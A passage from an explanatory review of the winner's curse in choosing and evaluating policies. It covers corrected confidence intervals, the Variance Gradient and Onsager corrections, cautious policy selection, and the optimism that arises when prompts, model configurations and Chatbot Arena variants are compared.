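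$$\frac{1-\Phi\big((x-\mu)/s\big)}{1-\Phi\big((c-\mu)/s\big)} .$$

The corrected estimate is the value of $\mu$ that makes this probability one half at the winner's observed score. It is too high exactly when that score is above the median of the truncated distribution, which happens half the time, so statisticians call it median-unbiased. Replacing one half with 0.025 and 0.975 gives the ends of a 95% confidence interval.

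The size of the correction depends on how far ahead the winner is. Both columns of this table are in units of the standard deviation of the winner's score.

| Lead over the runner-up | Amount to subtract from the winning score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.03 |

The correction is almost zero when the winner leads clearly, but it can be enormous when the lead is narrow, because an option whose true reward is far below the cut-off would, if it won, be expected to score barely above it. The confidence intervals can also be extremely wide then, and their average length is infinite.

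Andrews and colleagues show that little improvement is possible if the interval must be right 95% of the time for each possible winner. For most purposes, they recommend a weaker requirement, that the interval be right 95% of the time over all repetitions, whichever option wins. The simplest way to meet it is to widen the usual intervals until, 95% of the time, every option's interval covers that option's true reward. For independent scores, this takes 2.24 standard errors on each side with two options, 2.8 with ten and 3.28 with 50, compared with the usual 1.96. The winner's widened interval, which they call the projection interval, is wider than necessary when one option is clearly best.

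Their hybrid method combines the two approaches:

- The analyst calculates a projection interval at 99.5% confidence.
- The analyst then applies the truncated-distribution method, with the added assumption that the true reward lies inside that interval.
- This assumption fails at most 0.5% of the time, so the analyst compensates by using a confidence level of about 95.5% in the second step.

The hybrid estimate always lies within the projection interval. With two options, the deduction for a very narrow winner is therefore at most 3.0 standard errors, whereas the purely conditional method could deduct 6.8. This limit introduces a tiny bias, so the hybrid estimate is too high between 49.75% and 50.25% of the time.

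### Job training and neighbourhoods

Andrews and colleagues applied these methods to JOBSTART, a randomized trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites in the 1980s. The estimated gain in earnings over the third and fourth years was $6,547 per person at the Center for Employment Training in San Jose, and no more than $2,093 at any other site. The US Department of Labor then tried the San Jose model at 12 new sites, where the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135.

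The winner's curse was a plausible explanation. In simulations based on the trial, the winning site's estimate was too high by nearly $2,000 in the median case, and the usual 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 80% of the time. But San Jose won by about three standard errors, so the correction in the trial itself was negligible. The hybrid estimate is $6,545, with an interval from $3,420 to $9,538. If the programme had worked equally well at the new sites, the estimate there should have fallen between $2,531 and $10,529. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the true effects differed. The original standard errors are no longer available, so they had to reconstruct them, but the reconstructed errors would have to be at least 1.72 times too small to change the conclusion.

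Splitting the sample would also have avoided the bias, but it would have left less data for choosing the site. In the same simulations, choosing with half the data lowered the true effect at the chosen site by $514 on average, about a quarter of the effect achieved with the full data.

The second application is harder because the choice involves many near-ties. The Opportunity Atlas estimates where children from low-income families in each American census tract rank in the national income distribution as adults. Housing authorities in Seattle and King County used it to encourage families with housing vouchers to move to promising tracts. Andrews and colleagues selected the top third of tracts in each of the 50 largest commuting zones and estimated their advantage over the tracts where voucher families already lived.

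The uncorrected advantage averaged 12.25 percentile points. The hybrid method lowered it to 10.27, and the purely conditional method to 8.19. Hybrid intervals averaged about 3.5 points wide and lay above zero in all 50 zones. Conditional intervals averaged about 20 points wide and included zero in 22 zones. There are an enormous number of ways to select a third of a zone's tracts, and a guarantee for each selection separately leaves little information about the one made. A policy that acts in many situations raises the same difficulty. The hybrid method is usually the better choice for such a policy, since most users want to know whether the method of selection works rather than whether it works for one exact list.

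Andrews and colleagues also compared shrinkage on these data, in simulations that treated each zone's published estimates as the truth and added new noise. Without correction, the median error was an overestimate of 0.7 to 1.9 points, depending on the zone. With shrinkage using an estimated normal prior, it ranged from an underestimate of 1.2 points to an overestimate of 0.3, and shrinkage usually had the smallest typical error of any method. But its 95% intervals contained the true value less than 1% of the time in some zones and just over 80% in others, and did worst where the true values were furthest from a normal distribution. The hybrid intervals' coverage stayed close to 95% in every zone. So shrinkage with an imperfect prior may be the better method for a single forecast, but its intervals can overstate its precision.

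Later work extends the approach. Andrews and colleagues cite a method by Zrnic and Fithian (2022) that starts from the projection interval but shortens it when there is a clear winner. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) corrects the estimates at every rank in a league table, including the low ranks, where estimates tend to be too low. *Inference on Multiple Winners with Applications to Microcredit and Economic Mobility* (Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh, 2024) covers cases where several effects are selected at once, such as all those that reached statistical significance.

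### Measuring how the optimum responds to noise

The Variance Gradient Correction of Gupta and colleagues estimates the gap directly, and suits policies that make many separate decisions. Write $Z_j$ for the estimated reward of including item $j$, $e_j$ for its error, and $x_j$ for the decision, which is 1 if the policy includes the item and 0 if not. The total gap is the average of $\sum_j e_jx_j$, by the covariance identity. The analyst knows every $x_j$ but none of the errors, and gets round this in three steps:

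- Let $V(Z)$ be the highest measured total that any policy can reach. Raising one estimate $Z_j$ by a tiny amount raises $V$ by that amount times $x_j$, because the best policy usually stays the same. If the error $e_j$ grew by a small fraction $\eta$, then $V$ would rise by about $\eta\,e_jx_j$, which is $\eta$ times the quantity the analyst wants.
- The analyst cannot enlarge an unknown error, but can imitate the result. If the error is normal with standard deviation $s_j$, enlarging it by the fraction $\eta$ produces the same distribution as adding fresh normal noise $\delta_j$ with variance $(2\eta+\eta^2)s_j^2$.
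- The analyst adds this noise to one estimate at a time, solves the problem again, and averages the rise in $V$ over many draws of the noise.

Dividing by $\eta$ and adding up the items gives the correction,

$$D=\sum_j\frac1\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(Z+\delta_j)-V(Z)\,\big|\,Z\big],$$

where $Z+\delta_j$ means that only item $j$'s estimate has changed. The analyst subtracts $D$ from the measured total.

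In the 100-item example, the policy includes every item with a positive sample mean, so extra noise matters only for items with sample means near zero. For very small $\eta$, the correction becomes the error variance multiplied by the number of items per unit of reward near zero. On average, about 4.6 of the 100 items have a sample mean within 0.1 of zero, or 23.1 per unit of reward. Multiplying by the error variance of 2/3 gives $23.1\times2/3=15.4$, the gap found earlier. The analyst can estimate the gap by counting the items with sample means near zero, without knowing which items are good.

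Gupta and colleagues' simulations confirm this. The corrected total averaged 2.95, compared with a true total of 2.97. For a policy based on only two samples per item, the corrected total was −1.89 and the true total was −1.87. The formula tends to subtract slightly too much because $V$ curves upward, so a finite step overstates its slope.

These figures are averages over a million data sets, and the correction is much less reliable for a single data set. With 100 items, the number within 0.1 of zero has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so a correction based on this count would typically be wrong by about 7. With 10,000 items and still three samples of each, the count would be about 460, give or take 21, and the error in the correction would fall to about 5% of the gap. The estimate of the gap improves because there are more items near zero to count, although the individual decisions are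 no more accurate. A larger $\eta$ reduces the relative variation in the count by including items further from zero, but adds some bias.

Gupta and colleagues prove a version of this for problems whose decisions affect one another only weakly. With a fixed amount of data per item, the error relative to the true total shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/3}$ for $n$ items if the problem separates into small parts once a few shared decisions are fixed, and roughly like $n^{-1/4}$ if the items share only a few limits, such as a budget.

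The main assumption is that the errors are normal with known variances. The errors can be correlated if the analyst knows the correlations. Gupta and colleagues show that small mistakes in the variances add only a small bias, but this bias can matter when the gap is much larger than the true total. In the 100-item example, an analyst who thought the standard errors were 10% smaller than they are would subtract 12.5 instead of 15.4 and report a total of 5.9 when the true total is 3.0.

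The correction also works for policies that shrink the estimates or require a minimum estimate, so it can help choose among them. In the example, including only items with sample means above 0.6 earns 7.5, as much as using the exact prior did. The correction estimates the true total for any such cut-off without a prior, so an analyst with enough items could find a good cut-off by comparing corrected totals. Choosing the cut-off this way would normally bring back some of the gap, but Gupta and colleagues' error bounds hold for all the policies in the class at once. With only 100 items, the errors would be too large for a reliable comparison.

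### Drones for cardiac arrests

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on a plan to send defibrillators by drone to people in cardiac arrest in Ontario, so that bystanders could use them before the ambulance arrived. The planner chooses which of 31 existing paramedic, fire and police stations to use as drone depots, and which locations to serve by drone. The aim is to cut response times, which the planner can only estimate.

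In simulations of 50 to 3,200 cardiac arrests, based on a map of eight years of real ones, the bias of the Variance Gradient Correction approached zero as the number of arrests grew. Two-fold cross-validation remained biased because it scored plans built from half the data.

They then used each method to choose a plan. The plan chosen with the correction saved 1.43% more time overall than the one chosen by cross-validation. It did less than 1% worse for patients within 600 seconds of a depot, but saved 13.8% more time for those further away. The two plans differed mostly in remote areas, where the cross-validated plan more often sent drones that arrived after the ambulance. In another test with more data, the correction also did better than cross-validation with 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 folds.

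The geography and ambulance records were real, but Gupta and colleagues treated fitted response times as the truth and added normally distributed noise with known variances. The study shows that the method works on a realistic planning problem when its assumptions hold, but it does not test how well the method performs with real errors in predicted response times.

### When a reward model has already seen the records

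*High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation Without Sample Splitting Using an Onsager Correction* (Jain, Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) addresses a different kind of reuse, in which an analyst fits a reward model to logged data and then uses the same records in a doubly robust estimate. Each record influences the model's prediction for that record, so the prediction error is smaller than it would be on a new case. This influence fades when there are many more records than features, but not when the two numbers grow in proportion.

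One of their examples shows how large the resulting bias can be. Suppose the reward is always 1 and there are two actions, each with as many records as features. The old and new policies both choose between the actions by tossing a coin. The features are independent and normal with mean zero. For each action, the analyst trains a simple network that initially predicts zero, using one step of gradient descent with step size 0.5.

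- For a new case, the average prediction is zero. For a record in the training data, it is about 0.5, all of which comes from that record's own influence.
- The doubly robust estimate first averages the predictions for the two actions. Only the model for the action in the log has seen the record, so this adds 0.25.
- It then adds the observed reward minus the prediction for that action, which is $1-0.5=0.5$.

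The estimate is therefore about 0.75 when the true value is 1, and collecting more records does not help if the number of features grows equally fast. The policy was fixed in advance, so this error is not the winner's curse, which would make the estimate too high rather than too low.

The Onsager correction removes each record's own influence from its prediction. (The name comes from physics, where a similar term removes a particle's own effect on the field around it.) Suppose action $a$ has $N_a$ records with $d$ features each. After $t$ training steps, the correction replaces the input that record $i$ sends to the network's first hidden layer, $X_i^\top W^{(t)}$, with

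$$X_i^\top W^{(t)}+\frac{d}{N_a}\sum_{r=1}^{t}\eta_{r-1}\,\Psi_i^{(r-1)}\rho_{t,r}^\top .$$

Here $\eta_{r-1}$ is the size of a training step, $\Psi_i^{(r-1)}$ measures how strongly record $i$ affected the weights at that step, and $\rho_{t,r}$ is a matrix giving how much of that effect remains at step $t$. The analyst can calculate all three from a single training run. In the example, the added term is −0.5, which cancels the record's influence exactly. The models for the other actions were trained without record $i$, so their predictions need no correction.

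Jain and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate converges to the policy's true value even if the reward model never becomes accurate. The corrected predictions can also be used to decide when to stop training. The proofs require normally distributed features, rewards that depend on a single weighted sum of the features for each action, and a log whose action probabilities are known and the same for everyone. A randomized trial with fixed treatment probabilities can meet the last condition, but most historical records cannot.

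In simulations with 2,048 features and 4,096 records, the correction reduced the bias from 0.0149 to 0.0006. Its typical error was 0.0183, close to the 0.0185 for the best version of ten-fold cross-fitting tested, so its main advantage over splitting was a much shorter running time. The correction also reduced bias in simulations with non-normal features.

The theory requires a new policy that does not depend on the logged data. If the analyst chose the policy using the same records, the Onsager correction would not remove the part of the gap caused by that choice, and might enlarge it. The correction removes each record's influence on its own prediction, which should put the noise that the policy was fitted to back into the score, as cross-fitting only the reward model did in Li's tests.

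### What each method must know about the choice

| Method | What the analyst must know about the choice | What else the analyst must know |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian shrinkage | Nothing, if the choice used only data included in the posterior | The prior and the size of the errors |
| Conditional and hybrid inference | The exact rule and the scores of the losing options | The size of the errors and their correlations |
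| Projection interval | The full list of options | The size of the errors and their correlations |
| Variance Gradient Correction | The optimization problem, in a form the analyst can solve again | The size of the errors and their correlations |
| Onsager correction | That the choice did not depend on these data | The logging probabilities and the training run |

Leaving candidates out of the record can therefore make some corrections wrong without affecting others. Suppose a clinic reports a winning treatment that leads the next reported one by two standard errors, but leaves out a third treatment that was only half a standard error behind the winner. The conditional correction would then subtract 0.03 standard errors instead of 1.07. The omission would not change the correct Bayesian estimate for the winner if the true rewards and errors were independent and the reader already had the right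 prior. But a reader who had to estimate the prior from the published scores would be misled, because the missing score is evidence about how much treatments differ.

Informal decisions cause a similar problem. If the clinic's staff chose a treatment by discussing the results, no one can state the rule they followed or rerun it on altered data. That rules out the conditional and hybrid methods and the Variance Gradient Correction. The projection interval is still valid as long as it covers every treatment they might have chosen.

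## Can a policy be chosen so that its improvement is easier to confirm?

An analyst can consider the noise in each estimate when choosing a policy, and favour policies whose rewards the samples estimate precisely. Most corrections to the score don't change which policy is chosen.

### Choosing the highest floor

The simplest way to choose a policy whose improvement is easier to confirm is to pick the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward. When each sample shows the reward of every action, Hoeffding's inequality subtracts the same margin from every policy's measured reward, so this rule still picks the policy with the highest measured reward. The ranking can change if the margin depends on how noisy each policy's estimate is.

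Suppose a clinic has records of 90 patients on its old treatment, 54 of whom recovered, and 10 on a new one, 7 of whom recovered.

| Treatment | Measured rate | Standard error | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.70 | 0.145 | 0.42 |
| Old | 0.60 | 0.052 | 0.50 |

Each floor is the measured rate minus 1.955 standard errors, so under the normal approximation, both true rates are at or above their floors 95% of the time. The new treatment has the higher measured rate, but the old one has the higher floor, so the clinic keeps the old one.

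Swaminathan and Joachims applied this idea to logged data in 2015, under the name counterfactual risk minimization. Their method, POEM, looks for the policy with the highest value of

$$\hat V(\pi)-\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2(\pi)}{N}},$$

where $\hat V$ is the inverse-propensity-weighted estimate, $\hat\sigma^2$ is the sample variance of the weighted rewards, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is usually largest for policies that often take actions the earlier policy rarely took.

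### A guarantee for the chosen policy

Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, set the penalty so that the winning floor is itself a valid guarantee. Their rule picks the policy that maximizes

$$\hat V(\pi)-q\,\hat s(\pi),$$

where $\hat s(\pi)$ is the standard error of the policy's estimate. To find $q$, the analyst simulates the errors of all the policies together, divides each by its standard error, and records the largest. The 95th percentile of that largest error is $q$. All the floors, including the winner's, then hold at once with 95% probability. The simulation takes account of correlations, so $q$ can be well below the union bound's figure when the policies overlap. The guarantee requires the errors to be approximately normal.

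The rule also limits regret. When all the floors hold, the chosen policy earns at least its own floor, which is at least as high as the floor of the best policy $\pi^*$. The estimate for $\pi^*$ is more than 1.645 standard errors too low only 5% of the time. If there is a single best policy, it follows that with probability at least 90%,

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;(q+1.645)\,\hat s(\pi^*).$$

Only the noise in the best policy's estimate appears here. Inferior policies with noisy estimates matter only through their effect on $q$, whereas under the usual rule of choosing the highest estimate, one of them can be chosen by luck. In the earlier example, half the items are worthless, and their estimates are ten times as noisy as those of the good items. Among 1,000 items, the one with the highest estimate is almost always worthless, while the one with the highest floor is good about 98% of the time.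 Unlike shrinkage, choosing the highest floor needs no prior.

Chernozhukov and colleagues applied the rule to American social programmes, using published estimates of each programme's benefit per dollar of net government cost. Among eight programmes for adults over 25, a package of employment services had the highest estimate, 1.39, but its standard error was 1.11. With $q$ at about 3.2, its floor was −2.14. The rule put 97% of the budget into Medicaid for single adults, whose estimate was 1.16 with a standard error of 0.04. Nearly all the rest went to a job-training programme, and the floor for the whole allocation was 1.04.

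The rule sometimes favours noisy estimates over precise ones. For people aged 25 and under, the precisely measured programmes had low returns, and the two highest estimates (1.84 for the preschool programme Head Start and 1.43 for a college grant in Wisconsin) were noisy. The rule split the budget almost evenly between these two. Compared with spending everything on Head Start, this lowered the estimated return from 1.84 to 1.64. But the standard error fell from 0.47 to about 0.30, because independent errors partly cancel in a mixture, and so the floor rose from 0.48 to 0.76. Chernozhukov and colleagues inferred the standard errors from published ranges and assumed that the programmes' errors were independent, so these figures are more useful for illustrating the method than for setting a budget.

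Their example of a policy that acts on several types comes from a trial of savings schemes in Kenya. Sorting 691 people by sex and marital status gives four types, and with five options for each type there are 625 possible policies. The policy with the highest measured reward had measured spending on preventive health products of 890 shillings, with a floor of 100. The policy with the highest floor had measured spending of 587 shillings, with a floor of 366. Measured spending without any scheme was 299 shillings, but that figure is uncertain too, so a floor of 366 does not by itself prove an improvement. To prove one, an analyst should calculate floors for the difference from the old practice.

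### Choosing with a later test in mind

Organisations often plan to score a new policy on held-out records and adopt it only if the improvement is statistically significant. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani and colleagues choose the policy with that test in mind. They consider both its expected improvement over the policy that collected the data and its expected z-score, which is that improvement divided by the standard error of its inverse-propensity-weighted estimate. They then find every policy for which raising either quantity would lower the other.

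With one treatment and a control, the solution is short. Let $\tau_i$ be the treatment's effect on person $i$, let $\alpha_i$ be how far the new policy moves that person's probability of treatment from its old value, and let $\eta_i$ measure how noisily the held-out record shows the effect. Then

$$\text{improvement}=\frac1N\sum_i\tau_i\alpha_i,\qquad \text{variance of its estimate}=\frac1{N^2}\sum_i\eta_i\alpha_i^2 .$$

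For a given improvement, the variance is smallest when every $\alpha_i$ equals the same constant times $\tau_i/\eta_i$. The policy therefore changes most for people whose effects are large and well measured. While the constant is small, raising it increases the improvement and its standard error in the same proportion, so the z-score stays the same. Once the constant is large enough that someone's probability reaches 0 or 1, further improvement has to come from people whose effects are harder to measure, and the z-score falls.

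Suppose a coin toss decided whether each of 200 held-out patients was treated under the old policy, and treatment raises each patient's expected score from −0.1 to 0.1. Scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 in half the patients and 2 in the other half. The last column uses a one-sided 5% test.

| New policy | Expected improvement | Expected z-score | Chance of passing the test |
|---|---|---|---|
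| Treat everyone | 0.100 | 0.97 | 25% |
| Treat all the steady patients and 53% of the variable ones | 0.053 | 2.06 | 66% |

Treating everyone is the better policy, but the test would usually fail to confirm its improvement. The more cautious policy assigns treatment almost at random to patients whose outcomes vary widely. Their records then get almost the same weight under the old and new policies, so most of their noise cancels out of the comparison. Every policy on the trade-off assigns some people by chance, except the one with the highest expected reward.

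The analyst has to estimate the effects and the noise from training data, so the calculated trade-off is approximate. The method aims to improve the chosen policy's odds of passing the later test. Unlike the rule in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, it does not guarantee the policy any particular reward.

Bastani and colleagues tried the method on an experiment that randomly sent about 680,000 pharmacy patients one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination, or no message. They fitted models on 474,667 patients and tested policies on the other 203,429. Giving each patient the message with the best prediction was predicted to raise the vaccination rate by 20%, but the estimated rise on the test patients was 3.5% and not statistically significant. A policy from the trade-off had about the same estimated rise, but it was significant at the 95% level. A more cautious policy had about half the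 rise and was significant at the 99% level.

Bastani and colleagues describe these two policies by their results on the test patients, and seem to have picked them after scoring the whole range. If so, the stated confidence levels are somewhat too high, because they don't account for that choice. The paper recommends fixing a single policy in advance to avoid this problem.

They also simulated refugee placement. When no placement could help, no policy on the trade-off passed the test. When each location suited some refugees slightly better than others, the policy with the highest predicted employment failed the test, while more cautious policies with similar gains passed at up to the 99% level.

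### Acting on only some types

When a policy must assign an action to every type of person, its choices are guesses where the data are thin. In *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems*, Bastani and colleagues let a policy abstain on some of the $k$ types, who then receive the organisation's default treatment. The policy counts as an improvement if it beats giving everyone A when A is the default and also beats giving everyone B when B is the default.

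In the clinic with three age groups, one such policy gives A to the under-40s and B to the middle group. The over-65s get the default, so the clinic doesn't have to judge which treatment is better for them. If A is the default, the policy changes treatment only for the middle group, which raises the average recovery rate by 3.3 percentage points. If B is the default, it changes treatment only for the under-40s, which raises the average by 5 points.

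The paper compares three problems:

- *The best policy:* name the better treatment for every type.
- *An improving policy:* name one, or state that none exists.
- *Existence:* state whether any improving policy exists.

In each problem, the algorithm may decline to answer, but its probability of giving a wrong answer must be at most $\delta$. The difficulty of a problem is the number of samples per type and treatment that an algorithm needs to meet this limit and answer with probability at least $1-\delta$.

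Finding an improving policy needs no more samples than finding the best policy. If the best policy uses both treatments, it is itself an improving policy, leaving aside exact ties, and if it gives everyone the same treatment, no improving policy exists. Establishing that an improving policy exists needs no more samples than finding one, because finding one shows that it exists.

The best policy can be far harder to find, because it depends on the types for which the choice hardly matters. Bastani and colleagues show that

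$$n=\frac{8\sigma^2\ln(2k/\delta)}{\tau^2}$$

samples per type and treatment are enough to recognise effects of size $\tau$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference between one reward on each treatment. With 100 types and $\delta=0.05$, this is 67 samples for an effect as large as $\sigma$, and about 6,600 for an effect a tenth as large. To find the best policy, $\tau$ must be the smallest effect of any type. To find an improving one, it is enough that one type does clearly better on A and another clearly better on B.

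Confirming that a better policy exists can be even easier, because a test can pool evidence across types whose individual results are too noisy to interpret. Suppose there are 100,000 types, with one patient per type on each treatment, and the analyst already knows that some types do better on A. B is actually better by 1 unit for 10,000 types and worse by 1 unit for the other 90,000. The measured difference has a standard deviation of 3.3 in the types that benefit from B and 100 in the rest.

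- If B were better for no type, each type would favour B in the data with probability at most one half. At most 50,000 would do so on average, give or take about 160.
- In fact about 50,820 favour B, more than five standard deviations above that limit. Some types must do better on B.
- Among the types whose measured lead for B exceeds two standard deviations, about 450 really do better on B and 2,000 do worse. Above three standard deviations, the numbers are about 35 and 118.

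Treating either of these groups with B would do more harm than good, even though the analyst can be almost certain that B helps someone. The test in the paper uses the same principle but gives more weight to stronger leads. It squares each type's standardized lead, counts only the leads in one direction, and averages over all types. If no type benefits, the average should be at most about one half, and its random variation shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$. The test requires the average to be clearly above one half in both directions, because an improving policy needs some types that do better on each treatment.

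The earlier theorem, in which one sample per type and treatment is enough to establish that an improving policy exists, concerns a family of cases built in this way with large $k$. An algorithm is *monotone* if, whenever it gives B to one type, it also gives B to every type with a stronger standardized lead. In these cases, every monotone algorithm needs a number of samples that grows like $k^{\epsilon/2}$ to name an improving policy. This is because B harms so many types that some of them are almost certain to have stronger leads than the types that benefit, so the algorithm cannot give B to the types it helps without also giving it to some that it harms.

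The required number of samples grows slowly with the number of types. The theorem requires $\epsilon<1/8$, so multiplying the number of types by a million multiplies the required samples by less than 2.4. The result also depends heavily on the restriction to monotone algorithms. In the example with 100,000 types, an analyst who knows the noise levels could average the results of all the low-noise types. Their average lead for B would be about 30 standard errors above zero, so giving B to that whole group would be an improving policy. The same pooling would succeed in the theorem's own construction, where the types fall into three groups with different, known noise levels. Bastani and colleagues call the result a partial gap, and whether existence is ever much easier for unrestricted algorithms remains open.

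If a clinic knows only that an improving policy exists, that knowledge can help it decide whether to pay for a larger trial or record more about each patient. The clinic still doesn't know whom to treat differently.

### What caution costs

A rule that penalizes noise also penalizes good policies that happen to be measured imprecisely. The table uses the earlier clinic example, with 90 records on the old treatment and 10 on the new. The old treatment's true recovery rate is 0.6, and regret is in percentage points.

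| True rate, new treatment | Regret, highest measured rate | Regret, highest floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

Choosing by the floor helps patients when the new treatment is worse but hurts them more when it is better. If both cases are equally likely, it raises average regret from 2.7 points to 3.7. When the new treatment is better, the measured rate of the chosen treatment is also still about 5 points too high, so the clinic should report the floor or a held-out score.

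Chernozhukov and colleagues found both outcomes in simulations. They treated the estimates from three randomized trials as the truth, added new noise, and compared the two ways of choosing. Regret is a percentage of the best option's reward, and only 5% of runs exceed the "bad case".

| Simulation based on | Average regret, highest score | Average regret, highest floor | Bad case, highest score | Bad case, highest floor |
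|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles vaccinations in India | 8.0 | 8.9 | 32.1 | 12.8 |
| Vaccinations per dollar, same trial | 1.7 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Savings schemes in Kenya | 15.9 | 28.1 | 33.9 | 41.5 |
| Sobriety incentives in India | 1.4 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 2.2 |

For measles vaccinations, choosing the policy with the highest lower confidence bound gives a slightly worse result on average but prevents the worst mistakes. In the Kenyan case, this method does worse on every measure because the best policy also has the noisiest estimate. However, that simulation gave the 625 policies independent errors, while real policies that treat some types alike share data. The 95% confidence level is a reporting convention, and there is no particular reason to use it when the aim is to avoid regret. A smaller penalty for uncertainty gives up less reward but provides a weaker guarantee.

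In logged data, the actions measured badly are usually those people rarely took, so a cautious choice of policy stays closer to existing practice. In the flu study, for example, the policy with the highest predicted vaccination rate shared only 4.5% of its probability with the random assignment that collected the data. The policy that passed at the 95% level shared 7.4%, and the one that passed at the 99% level shared 36%.

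The preference can also reinforce itself. A clinic that keeps its old treatment because it has only ten records of the new one will collect more records of the old one, and the new treatment will stay at a disadvantage. At present the new treatment needs a measured lead of about 18 percentage points to be chosen. If the clinic tried each treatment on 50 patients, the two deductions would be almost equal, and the treatment with the higher measured rate would nearly always have the higher floor.

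## How large is the gap when AI systems are tuned and compared?

A developer who tries eight prompts on the same test questions and keeps the best is in the same position as the clinic. Developers also choose among trained versions of a model, settings, and the answers a model gives to a single question. The size of the gap depends heavily on how developers collect the scores.

### Eight configurations of one language model

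In the language-model experiment described earlier, Viakhirev and colleagues used 64 questions from MMLU-Pro to choose among eight configurations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model. The configurations combined two levels of randomness, prompts with and without worked examples, and answers with and without step-by-step reasoning. Either all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, or each answered eight questions of its own.

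They repeated the experiment on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The table gives their results in percentage points. The gap is the sum of optimism over the best and regret.

| Benchmark | Optimism, shared questions | Regret | Gap | Optimism, separate questions | Regret | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.09 | 0.44 | 3.53 | 18.87 | 2.54 | 21.41 |
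| MATH-500 | 1.19 | 0.92 | 2.11 | 13.71 | 1.39 | 15.10 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.75 | 0.42 | 2.17 | 8.18 | 0.30 | 8.48 |
| GSM8K | 1.09 | 0.48 | 1.57 | 6.87 | 0.45 | 7.32 |

The gap was 3.9 to 7.2 times as large when each configuration was scored on separate questions. Each score then rests on an eighth as many questions, which alone makes its standard error 2.8 times as large. The scores also no longer share errors that would cancel in the comparison. The larger errors hide more of the true differences between configurations.

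The full study has 448 combinations of candidates, number of questions and scoring method. Of these, 168 involve the language model, and the rest involve small classifiers of handwritten digits, tumours and wines. In all 220 pairs precise enough to compare, scoring the candidates on shared questions gave less optimism than scoring them on separate questions. In the median pair, separate questions gave 4.85 times as much optimism.

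On ARC-Challenge, the 100% ceiling limits the gap. The eight configurations have true accuracies between 89.5% and 91.7%. When each answers only eight questions, at least one usually gets all eight right, so the winning score is close to 100% and the optimism is close to its maximum of 8.3 points. A normal approximation predicts 13.1 points, which would put the average winning score above 100%.

One set of candidates consisted of copies of the same digit classifier, trained with different random seeds. Among eight copies, the best had a true accuracy 1.1 points higher than the worst. When the copies were compared on the same 64 images, the winner's score exceeded its true accuracy by 1.13 points on average. Viakhirev and colleagues conclude that most of the best seed's apparent advantage is luck.

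Their advice is to report an upper limit on the overstatement along with the winning score. The calculation uses only data the developer already has, together with the sharp constant for the kind of dependence between the errors. For MMLU-Pro with 64 shared questions:

- Each configuration's score has a standard error of about 6 points. The eight variances add up to about 288, and the square root of that is 17.0.
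- The scores are positively correlated, so the constant for eight candidates is 7/8 and the limit is 14.9 points.

The actual gap was 3.53 points, so a developer who subtracted the whole limit would report a figure that is far too low. The limit is closer to the gap for separate questions, at 31.8 points compared with 21.41. The study also leaves out some sources of noise, because each configuration answered the benchmark questions only once or twice and nobody retrained the language model.

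### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into scores on a scale like chess ratings. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and a 17-point lead about 52%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena and published a score only for the one they released. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Because the other scores are unpublished, no one outside the companies and Chatbot Arena can measure the gap directly.

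They therefore ran their own small experiment, submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The 95% intervals were about 21 points either way, so each score had a standard error of about 11. With errors of that size, two copies of a model would differ by 12 points on average, and the higher score would on average be 6 points too high. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, a difference that is probably part luck and part real.

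With real differences among the variants, a high top score says little about the size of the gap. Suppose the true scores of $K$ variants are normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau$, and the measured scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation $s$. The top measured score is above the variants' average by

$$c_K\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}=\underbrace{\frac{c_K\,\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}}_{\text{real advantage}}+\underbrace{\frac{c_K\,s^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}}_{\text{gap}},$$

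where $c_K$ is again the average of the highest of $K$ standard normal errors. For 27 variants, $c_K$ is about 2.0. If the variants are identical and $s=11$, the winner appears 22 points above average and all of that is luck. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20, the winner appears 46 points above average, but 35 of those points are real and the gap is only 11.

Much of the dispute that followed was about this distinction. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing. In one place they estimated that testing 20 variants raised the top score by about 50 points, and in another that testing ten raised it by about 100. In a technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the site's organisers objected that the simulation combined real differences between variants with sampling error, and that helping a company find its best model is part of what a benchmark is for. The size of the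 increase also depends on how much the simulated variants were assumed to differ.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* reports a simulation that gave an overestimate of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is plausible for identical models. If every vote is an even contest, 3,000 votes give a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of 50 such errors averages 14 points. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. LMArena runs the site, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* was written mostly by people who worked at Cohere, which competes on it.

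LMArena also points out that votes keep arriving after a model's release, so the overestimate fades, though only gradually if the old votes still count. A model with 3,000 votes from private testing and 2,000 new ones would keep about 60% of its original overestimate, or 6.6 of 11 points. If more than ten models had been in private testing at once, LMArena planned to label a model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. Using only votes cast after the release would remove the overestimate.

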